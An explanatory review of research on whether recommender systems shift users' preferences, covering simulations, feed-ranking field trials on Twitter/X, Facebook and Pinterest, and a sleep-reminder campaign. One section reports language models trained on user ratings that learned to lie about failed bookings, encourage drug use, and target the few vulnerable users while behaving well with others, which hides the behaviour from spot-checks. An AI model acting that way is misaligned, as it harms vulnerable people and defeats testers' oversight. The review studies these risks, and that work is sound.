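The training data were also unusually favourable. Half of the histories came from a recommender that picked slates at random, and the rest from one that showed an even spread of content 80% of the time. A platform's logs mostly record what earlier engagement-optimising recommenders showed, so forecasts for a very different recommender would be less reliable.

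### Penalising departures from a trusted range

Once a platform can predict a shift in users' preferences, it has to decide whether the shift is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", a small set of changes that they trust not to be too harmful, and penalise a policy for taking users far from them. This avoids having to define good preferences. Their two reference points are the preferences a user started with and what they call her natural preferences, those she would have developed under a random recommender.

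For each item a user chooses, the program also calculates its value under both sets of reference preferences. Suppose the recommender has moved Ana's preferences from 130° to 270°, while a random one would have moved them to 80°. An item at 270° is now worth 1 to her, but it is worth −0.77 by her initial preferences and −0.98 by her natural ones, a total of −0.75. If her preferences had stayed at 130° and she had chosen an item there, the three values would have been 1, 1 and 0.64, a total of 2.64. Training on the total therefore strongly favours a policy that leaves her preferences at 130°.

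The table gives the average totals over simulated histories when the researchers trained and judged each policy using the true rule of change.

| Policy | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

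Without the penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but the items users chose had no value or negative value by their earlier preferences. With the penalty, the long-horizon policy did best by both reference standards. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, to less than the ordinary myopic policy achieved, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. A company judged on engagement would be unlikely to accept that loss voluntarily.

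The researchers also trained policies entirely on users simulated by their network, as a platform would have to. The penalty still worked. When measured on the true simulated users, the three values summed to 15.52 with it and 3.36 without it. But the network overestimated the value of manipulative policies. For the unpenalised long-horizon policy in the table, it estimated a value of 2.05 by natural preferences, when the true figure was −1.09. It correctly ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one, but an auditor who used it to assess the unpenalised policy alone would have wrongly concluded that the policy was not harmful.

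The random baseline is not neutral either. In this simulation, it moved most users towards 80°, and on a real platform a random selection from billions of videos might bore users or drive them away. Carroll and colleagues chose it because it at least takes the choice away from the recommender. They also acknowledge that they designed the setting so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that some real settings may not give it the opportunity to do so.

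### Choosing items and writing text

The recommenders in these experiments had only three, six or ten kinds of item to show, yet two of them learned to move users in a profitable direction over many steps. A system that writes its own output can do more in a single step. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied such systems in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, training language models to win approval from simulated users.

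Other language models played the users, who talked to the system about personal troubles, asked for help with bookings, wanted advice on things they were considering, or raised political questions. The simulated users then rated the conversation. Training reinforced replies that earned high ratings and discouraged those that earned low ones. The models reliably learned to deceive and manipulate users, although nobody specifically rewarded them for doing so. Some told users that a booking had gone through when it had failed, and some encouraged users in harmful behaviour such as taking drugs.

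When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models also learned to recognise those users and target them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A tester who sampled a few dozen conversations could easily miss this. The researchers tried further safety training and using another language model to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

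Recommenders can also target users without writing text, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's did when it treated left-wing and right-wing users differently. A system that writes text can also make false statements about a particular user's situation. A recommender can show Ana a misleading video about airlines only if somebody has made one, and no video in the catalogue claims to confirm her flight to Lisbon. A language model can write a false confirmation, answer her when she doubts it, and phrase it differently for the next customer.

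Polarising a user increases the system's reward only through later recommendations, so a short horizon removes much of the incentive. But a lie about a booking can increase the reward immediately, without any change in the user's tastes, if she gives her rating before she finds out. Some of the worst behaviour in the text experiments was therefore closer to clickbait than to an induced preference shift, and a short horizon would not have prevented it.

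These experiments do not isolate the effect of the action space, because they also differ in the reward, the training method and the users. A fair test would give one system a fixed list of replies, let another write freely, and train both on the same users. The text experiments share the main weakness of the others, which is that the researchers decided which simulated users would be vulnerable. A language model playing a gullible person may also reward flattery or lies more readily than a real person would.

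### A model fitted to real retweets

Researchers can instead estimate a simulation's behaviour from data. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello did this in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), using Italian political and news debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. They kept only people and accounts that were active every month, which left each month with 75 to 90 prominent accounts, such as newspapers and politicians, and about 7,400 to 9,400 users who retweeted them.

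The model predicts how often a user will retweet an account by multiplying three quantities:

expected retweets = posts seen × share of those posts from the account × probability of retweeting each one

Exposure consists of the number of posts a user sees, which depends on how much she retweeted in the previous month, and the share from each account, which depends on how often the account posts and how popular it was with similar users. Engagement is the probability that she retweets a post, which depends on how much of the account's output she retweeted before. Pisani and colleagues fitted the six parameters that control these relationships separately for each month.

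In 54 of 55 months, the fitted model described users' retweets better than the assumption that everyone would repeat the previous month's behaviour. The exception was March 2020, when the first Covid lockdown began in Italy. The model also followed monthly changes in the average number of retweets and in how widely users spread their attention, with correlations of about 0.85. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, for segregation, the extent to which accounts' audiences split into separate groups.

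To simulate a chronological feed, Pisani and colleagues showed each user only posts from accounts that user had retweeted in the previous month, in proportion to how often those accounts posted. When everyone had this feed, retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user per month, although they rose in about a third of simulations. This was a modest fall, since observed monthly averages were between 11 and 52. Attention became more diverse in every simulation, by the equivalent of about one extra account per user. Segregation also fell in every simulation, and in 86% of simulations when only a tenth of users had the feed.

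An invented example shows why attention spreads out under a chronological feed. Last month, Ana retweeted one newspaper nine times and another once. She now has a 30% chance of retweeting any post she sees from the first and a 10% chance for the second. Suppose a curated feed shows her 36 posts from the first newspaper and 4 from the second. She retweets about 11, nearly all from the first. If the newspapers post equally often, a chronological feed shows her 20 posts from each, and she retweets about 8, a quarter of them from the second. She engages less, and with a more diverse mix of posts, although her tastes haven't changed.

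The direction of the diversity result therefore depends heavily on how the model represents the two feeds. The data record retweets but not what people saw, so the model's formulas determine how exposure is separated from engagement. The model also assumes that users never retweet an account they ignored in the previous month, so it leaves out any new accounts that a curated feed might lead them to retweet. Field trials of chronological feeds have measured individual outcomes, so they do not directly test the simulated fall in segregation.

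Pisani and colleagues also simulated two ways of changing users' behaviour: short videos that warn about manipulation techniques, and prompts to think about accuracy. Neither had much effect on segregation. They conclude that, for the interventions they studied, changing what people see affects the structure of the debate more than changing how they respond to it. They add that this may be partly because the behavioural measures had small effects in the original experiments and applied only to accounts classed as untrustworthy, while the chronological feed affected every account.

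This model is a much more credible description of real users than the toy news feed or the political recommender, but it leaves out the process those experiments were about. It doesn't carry the effects of a new feed from one month to the next, and it holds accounts' posting fixed, so it cannot show whether the feed would change what Ana wants or what newspapers publish.

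## Experiments on real users: engagement ranking against other rankings

Pisani and colleagues had to simulate a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, because they could not change what anyone saw on Twitter. Other researchers have changed real users' feeds by working with a platform, paying users to change a setting, or writing browser extensions that reorder posts before they appear on screen. Nearly all of them studied American users and political posts, so there is much less experimental evidence about entertainment or shopping.

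Many of these trials measure affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the opposing political party. They often use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers often express other effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people or posts ordinarily differ. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 SD moves an average person to about the 69th percentile, and one of 0.03 SD only to about the 51st.

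### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the participant, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order, and answered questions about every tweet.

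The engagement ranking chose angrier tweets, particularly about politics. The table shows how its tweets differed on average from those in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

The engagement ranking's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 SD. They left readers feeling worse about the other party (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD).

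Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological feed. Yet the engagement ranking chose political tweets that they wanted less. Together, these results are good evidence of a proxy gap, but only for political content. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the engagement ranking's choices, which made them a little happier as well as angrier.

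Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety with the engagement ranking, though Milli and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They had reasoned that platforms test whether users come back, and that pleasant feeds should bring people back. Perhaps unpleasant tweets don't drive people away, or do so too slowly for a company's tests to detect.

Because every participant judged tweets from both feeds, differences between people cannot explain these results. But answering questions about twenty tweets is different from scrolling past them, and participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also affects the chronological feed, because people discover accounts to follow through its recommendations and authors may learn to write what it promotes. The comparison may therefore understate the effects of engagement ranking over several years.

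### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to build a third feed for each person. A tweet scored 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and the new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier.

However, almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The stated-preference feed and the engagement feed also did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either party. If a Democrat rejects tweets that insult Democrats and welcomes tweets that insult Republicans, ranking by her stated preferences gives her a more pleasant feed without improving her view of Republicans.

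The small pool of tweets may have contributed to this. The new feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had picked, and people might have welcomed civil tweets from the other party if there had been more of them. The score also had only three possible values, so many tweets tied, and the researchers broke the ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far fewer hostile tweets without containing more from the reader's own side. This suggests that a platform could reduce hostility considerably without overruling what users say they want.

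### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Feeling worse about a party after reading one tweet is different from becoming more hostile to it, so researchers have to change people's feeds for longer to test for lasting effects.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, run with the help of their owner, Meta. From September to December 2020, the researchers gave some consenting users a chronological feed and left others with the platform's ranking. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and, on Facebook, saw 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers detected no change in polarisation or other political attitudes. Participants were unusually active users. According to the science news service Scimex, those who kept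 the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American monthly user.

In a companion trial, about 23,000 Facebook users received feeds without reshared posts for three months. Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports that this greatly reduced the political news they saw but changed neither polarisation nor individual political attitudes. However, their knowledge of the news fell.

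Meta's involvement raised a question about the project's independence. In Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the project's academics report that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and had no say over the conclusions. But Meta controlled the algorithm that served the comparison group. In early November 2020, it made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, known as "break glass" measures, to push down untrustworthy sources of election news.

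In a letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, five researchers led by Chhandak Bagchi objected that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for these changes. Bagchi's group estimated that the changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to Courthouse News. In *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, Jackson (2024) called for more information about them.

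Suppose the emergency changes had applied throughout the trial and had cut content from untrustworthy sources by 24%. The chronological feed would then have shown about 28% more of this content than the usual algorithm, instead of 69% more. If the cut had been more than about 41%, the chronological feed would have shown less of it than the usual algorithm. Neither figure is an estimate of the true difference, because the changes covered only part of the trial and the two research teams may have counted different content. Still, the objection seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protected people from untrustworthy sources. It casts less doubt on the finding about attitudes, although that finding also comes from comparing a chronological feed with an unusually restrictive algorithm.

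Tom Cunningham, lead author of the workshop report on non-engagement signals, raises a different problem in the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* He calculates that changing Facebook's ranking for about six weeks altered affective polarisation by less than 0.03 SD, while polarisation across the country had grown by 1.1 SD. But an effect of 0.03 SD every six weeks would add up to 1.1 SD in under five years if it accumulated. Cunningham concludes that the trials were too small to test whether social media had contributed substantially to polarisation, though he doubts for other reasons that it had.

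### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Researchers may also see no effect when they remove an algorithm because its main effect has already happened. To test this, they need people who have not been using it.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited users of X, which let people choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Before the trial, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it. Some participants therefore switched to the algorithmic feed, some switched to the chronological feed, and the rest stayed on the feed they already used. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

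The table compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. It gives effects in standard deviations (SD), with 95% confidence intervals where the paper's main text includes them.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
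| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes together | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions somewhat more conservative. For example, about 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it off did not move opinions back. If the effects were symmetrical, switching it off would have lowered the combined measure of attitudes by 0.12 SD. A fall that large is very unlikely, since the reported estimate and p-value imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06.

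A browser extension recorded what some participants saw. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It promoted conservative posts considerably more than liberal ones. People who switched the algorithm on also started to follow more conservative activists.

Those follows probably explain part of the asymmetry. If Ana follows three activists she discovered through the algorithm, she will still see their posts after returning to the chronological feed, because it draws on the accounts she follows. Gauthier and colleagues examined the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the trial. Conservative accounts supplied about 60% more posts in the feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of those who had stayed off it, a difference of 9.0 percentage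 points (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5).

The asymmetry may instead reflect differences between the people in the two starting groups. People had to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who did may react differently to the algorithm. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. A better test would move chronological users onto the algorithm for seven weeks and then move a random half of them back.

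The survey results are nevertheless the best evidence in these trials that a platform's own ranking can change people's opinions, because everyone answered the same questions whichever feed they had used. The new follows are weaker evidence of an induced preference shift, because people are more likely to follow accounts they come across, even if their preferences haven't changed. Ana might have followed the same three activists a year earlier if she had come across them then.

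The effects also seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this reliably. Another platform, or X in another year, might not shift opinions in the same direction.

### Removing hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one feature of a feed, whereas switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many at once. Their browser extension passed each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes.

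The researchers ran two experiments at the same time in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed them. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's political side. Each experiment had a control group that saw X's usual order. Each lasted ten days, and the extension made no changes during the first three, which served as a baseline.

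Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals come close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because two separate experiments produced effects in the predicted, opposite directions. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

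The two effects are surprisingly similar in size, given that the reduction removed about 15 hostile posts a day and the increase added only about 4. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile before the changes. Adding a hostile post may have a larger effect than removing one, particularly if the added posts suit the reader's politics, but the intervals are too wide to establish this.

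Less hostile feeds also made people less angry and sad while reading. After the experiment, the researchers found no difference in the emotions people associated with the previous week on social media.

### Five alternative rankings for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects can last. The team invited other researchers to design rankings that would improve relations between political groups, chose three entries and added two rankings of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 participants to one of the five rankings or to a control group. A browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers from September 2024 to February 2025.

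One ranking moved up "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning. A second did this and moved down insults and outrage. A third recommended posts that defied political stereotypes, such as a liberal organisation's post taking a conservative position. The fourth replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. The last added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

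Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-term national increase of about 0.6 degrees a year. People felt warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own. The rankings had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news, even though one of them added news.

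This evidence is encouraging but fragile. The researchers tested ten main outcomes and found significant effects on three. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one result at the 5% level, the level the polarisation result reached, would still be about 40%. But four of the five rankings were meant to reduce polarisation, and the estimated effect of all five was a reduction. Only two of these effects were individually significant: those of the ranking that also moved down insults and outrage (−0.042 SD) and the one that added news (−0.044 SD).

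The rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. The rise suggests that X's own ranking may not have been maximising active time. Twitter's ranking in 2023, like X's in 2026, was based on predictions of many kinds of engagement, and the ranking that does best on such a mixture may not be the one that keeps people on the site longest. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can sometimes serve society better without losing engagement, which seems right for X but less clearly so for Facebook and Reddit.

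Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant loss of engagement when they moved hostile posts down. Political posts got more engagement than others, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. By contrast, Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues as causal evidence that toxic content attracts engagement. These findings are compatible because toxicity includes personal insults unrelated to political parties. They suggest that an engagement optimiser will not always gain by choosing the most hostile political post.

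Reports of good experiences on the platforms fell slightly under the new rankings, by 0.038 SD overall, mainly because of the rankings that added news (−0.068 SD) or challenged stereotypes (−0.064 SD). Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news upsets people, that posts which contradict their preconceptions can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones they valued. Together with the Twitter results, this indicates that replacing engagement would not remove the conflict between giving people what they want and reducing hostility. The preference-based feed on Twitter gave people more of what they wanted but left attacks on their opponents in place, while adding news made people less hostile but made their experience slightly worse.

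### Half an hour of slanted videos

Popular accounts of radicalisation often concern YouTube, but experiments are harder to run on the real site. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead built an imitation of it, using videos and recommendations collected from YouTube, for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 participants in total.

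In three of the experiments, participants started with an assigned video and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. Two of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations grow more extreme over time. Participants watched an assigned sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became steadily more extreme.

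The recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on political attitudes. The assigned opening video did affect the attitudes of political moderates, which shows that the surveys could detect some persuasion and makes the null result more informative.

But the slanted recommendations were a weak treatment. If a viewer starts with a video from her own side and then picks at random four times, she will watch on average only about half a video more from her side with the slanted version than with the balanced one. If she always picks her own side, she will watch the same number either way, because both versions always offer at least one such video. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out effects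 from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people. Their experiments are weak evidence about the effects of a year of somewhat slanted recommendations, though they are strong evidence that one session does not radicalise ordinary viewers.

### Why the results differ

Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on the algorithm had an effect of almost exactly zero on affective polarisation. This seems inconsistent with two of the other findings. On Twitter, the engagement ranking chose more hostile tweets than a chronological feed did, and on X, hostile posts made people colder towards the other party.

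One likely reason is the size of the change in what people saw. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts, and they excluded anyone whose feed contained very little politics. X's algorithm raised the share of political posts by only about 4 percentage points compared with the chronological feed. It also raised the share of posts from entertainment accounts by 9 points, which may have diluted the hostility. A ranking can show people angrier political posts without much changing how much anger they see overall.

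The trials also measured different outcomes. Gauthier and colleagues found that views on current events changed, but partisanship and affective polarisation did not. They suggest that partisanship and polarisation are more rigid, which would explain the difference. Someone may change her mind about a criminal investigation in seven weeks without changing how she feels about a party she has opposed for twenty years. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about polarisation, as many researchers do, they would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect.

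Longer trials do not necessarily find larger effects, because a mood may pass within hours even though a newly followed account can supply posts for years. In the ten-day trial, the effect on warmth was somewhat larger when people answered within the feed (3.2 degrees) than after the trial ended (2.1 degrees), though the difference could be chance. The six-month trial also found a small effect, but its browser extension did not work on phones, where most social media use takes place, so participants saw the platforms' own rankings much of the time.

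The results of these experiments also depend on what users' feeds were like beforehand. In 2020, many of the Facebook users who switched to a chronological feed had presumably been following accounts that the algorithm had suggested, and they continued to see posts from those accounts. This could explain why that trial found no change in attitudes, just as switching the algorithm off changed nothing on X. People who leave a platform stop seeing those accounts too, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. But deactivation also removes friends' posts and arguments in the comments, so that experiment can't show how much of the reduction was due to ranking.

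None of the trials changed the feeds of enough people to alter what others post. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects, since politicians and journalists would adapt to it and users who became less polarised would share posts that are less polarising. This is plausible, but their trial cannot test it.

### What the trials cannot reveal about the recommender

All of these designs measure how changing the ranking of content affects people, but they do not show why a platform's system learned the ranking it uses. In the browser-extension trials, the researchers chose the new rankings themselves, so the effects on participants cannot show what engagement training would produce.

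The trials of the platforms' own rankings come closer, but their results fit several explanations. X's algorithm might have promoted conservative posts in 2023 because they attracted more engagement or because staff had set weights that favoured them. Elon Musk's politics can hardly be the whole explanation, since an earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before he bought the platform. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, as one would expect if the algorithm simply picked popular posts.

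The trials also don't show that X's recommender had an incentive to shift opinions. People who switched the algorithm on engaged more and became more conservative, but they might have engaged more simply because the posts were more entertaining. To establish an incentive, researchers would have to show that becoming more conservative made people engage more afterwards, and that training rewarded the system for that later engagement.

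## Experiments inside platforms: longer horizons and feedback loops

Several companies have trained recommenders to count later engagement as well as the immediate response, and have published the results of live tests. These tests show whether planning ahead increases engagement among real users, but they tell us less about why. A recommender with a longer horizon might put the same videos in a better order, learn sooner what Ana likes, or change what she likes, and any of these could raise her watch time.

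### Planning within a session

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pinterest system that plans over a single visit. The engineers built a simulator from an existing ranking model, which they had trained on 700 million sessions to predict whether a user would save, watch or hide a video, or leave. They trained the new policy on these simulated users, and its reward at each step was the predicted probability of a save. With a discount factor of 0.75, a save ten videos later counted about 6% as much as an immediate one.

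In a live test on 40 million users, the engineers compared this policy with a greedy one that always picked the videos most likely to earn an immediate save. The planning policy raised the number of videos watched by 8.85%, the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, and saves by 3.69%.

These figures probably exaggerate what planning adds. Platforms usually rank by a weighted mix of predictions, and a myopic ranker that gave some weight to watching might have closed much of the gap. Saves are the fairest comparison, because both policies were optimised for them. Saves rose less than views, so saves per video watched fell by nearly 5%. The engineers describe their goal as user satisfaction, but their live results cover only watching, saving and session length. The engineers report a fall in hidden videos only in simulation, and give no figures for return visits or for how people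 felt about the longer sessions.

The simulator also blurs the difference between learning Ana's tastes and changing them. It predicts her next response from a fixed summary of her interests, the latest videos and what she did with them. The policy has the same information, so the simulated Ana has no hidden tastes to discover. Planning ahead can help only by keeping her from leaving or by using one video to raise her predicted response to later ones. But a correlation in past sessions can appear in the simulator as an effect, so the policy may show videos to create an interest in politics when such videos only revealed that interest in the past sessions. The live gains suggest that some of the policy's plans worked on real people, but don't show which ones.

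*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* provides weaker evidence. It used a public dataset of music listening, in which a like earned 1 point and hearing a whole track earned 0.1. The system achieved higher estimated rewards per session than models trained to predict the next track, but nobody had heard the new recommendations, so the estimates relied partly on a model of how listeners would respond.

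### Planning across visits

Training a recommender to increase return visits is harder because Ana may come back days later, for reasons unrelated to anything she saw. Engineers therefore look for earlier behaviour that predicts her return.

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, studied Pinterest users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving items and exploring related ones in depth predicted this change, but clicking on many items did not, once the researchers adjusted for how much each person had seen. They therefore trained Pinterest's rankers to predict what users would do later in a visit, as well as their immediate response.

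*Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranker that another Pinterest team trained to predict whether users would save an item and return to it within a week. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the use of reinforcement learning at Kuaishou to strengthen ties between viewers and particular creators, even if their interactions were days apart.

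| Test | What training rewards | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, deeper visits | Saves, downloads and screenshots later in the visit | Time in app +0.10%, weekly active users +0.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, new interests | Engagement with items unlike the user's past interests | Time spent +0.15%, saves on the home feed +0.42% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Saving an item and returning to it | Active users +0.1% |
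| Li and colleagues, short videos | Continued interaction with the same creator | Watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |

These gains are far smaller than RecoMind's. They matter commercially at this scale, and Li and colleagues describe even a 0.02% gain in retention as highly significant for Kuaishou. But gains this small give little support to the idea that planning ahead greatly increases the engagement a recommender can get from its users.

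Proxies for return visits can also mislead. Wang and colleagues penalised items that users opened and abandoned within a second. Overall results on the home feed improved at first, but longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging less and returning less often. The engineers shortened the limit to half a second for these users, after which the trends were positive for both groups. Jiang and colleagues found that people who soon return to a saved item are more active over the following month, but they warn that this may be because active people return sooner anyway.

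Rewarding new interests comes closest to deliberately trying to change what people want. Pinterest's engineers doubled the weight of training examples in which a user engaged with something unlike her previous interests, because they thought retention depends partly on helping people find new uses for the site. If Ana starts saving garden designs, the ranker may have found an interest she already had or given her a new one, and either would count as a success in the test.

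Li and colleagues reported a much larger effect on a feed of live streams, where viewers can buy virtual gifts for the streamer. Revenue rose by 38.64% (95% interval 13.43% to 60.31%), while the number of people sending gifts each week rose by only 5.37%. If gifts supplied all the revenue, the average giver spent about 32% more. The published results don't show whether a few people accounted for most of the increase, or whether givers were later glad to have spent the money. These omissions are serious because the system was trained to encourage gifts.

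### A sleep reminder that kept people up

A campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms provides more direct evidence about feedback between users and a recommender. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly video messages, generally under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform promoted these videos to a randomly assigned 10% of its users and left the rest with the ordinary ranking. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compare 100,000 people from each group.

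Between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranker added a small bonus to the reminders' scores for users in the campaign group. The bonus made a reminder more likely but did not guarantee one, and it stopped once a user had received a reminder. Users get about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed at most one recommendation in 400. About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

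The campaign group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the large majority of the group who received no reminder. If the whole increase came from the people who received a reminder because of the campaign, their late-night use rose by an amount equal to about 93% of the overall average. The increase relative to their own earlier use was probably smaller. A third of all users never opened the app at night during the campaign, so the people it reached had probably been watching more than average to begin with.

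The reminders may have worked as intended for a few people. Among users who had not opened the app at night during the previous week, late-night use was about 2.4% lower in the campaign group, though this could easily be chance.

Late-night use remained higher after the campaign ended, by 6.9% in the first week and 3.6% in the eighth, and chance is an unlikely explanation for either difference. The evidence for a lasting rise in total use is weaker. The estimated increase was between 0.8% and 1.0% for six weeks, but the 95% interval for the first week ran from roughly zero to 1.7%. By the seventh week, the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

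### Did the recommender learn, or did the users change?

Luo and colleagues think the campaign corrected the recommender's mistaken estimate of its users' tastes, a process they call forced exploration. Suppose Ana would be happiest with celebrities in 30% of her feed, but the system estimates 10% and shows her that. On an ordinary evening, she sees too few celebrity videos to provide much evidence against the estimate. In their model, the system changes its policy only if new evidence moves the estimate far enough to make updating worthwhile. If the threshold is five percentage points and ordinary data move the estimate from 10% to 12%, the policy stays the same. If Ana's response to a boosted video moves the estimate to 20%, the system updates. Her feed is then closer to what she wants even after the bonus has ended, although her tastes have not changed.

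The researchers found lasting changes in what the platform recommended, which supports this account. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of the feed was 3.9% larger in the campaign group than in the control group, and books' share was 2.4% smaller. Categories that celebrity fans already tended to see generally gained the most. People also became more likely to watch whatever the system recommended, but this increase did not clearly follow the same pattern across categories. Luo and colleagues argue that it would have if the reminders had simply advertised celebrity culture. Viewing of live streams, which this recommender does not control, did not change, so people probably had not come to like the app more in general.

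However, a recommender also adapts when its users change. If a week of late nights had made Ana keener on games, she would have watched more of them and the system would have recommended more. The ranker also uses the time of day, so some of the new mix may only reflect that she was watching later.

The size of the effect is another difficulty. The average user was already getting about eight celebrity videos a day, and even the fifth of users with the fewest were getting about three. One more clip seems too little to correct a serious misjudgement of a user's tastes. The celebrity category's share then rose by only 0.6%, much less than that of games. Luo and colleagues expected the largest correction among people with moderate previous exposure, about whom the system had the most to learn. The estimates fit this, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

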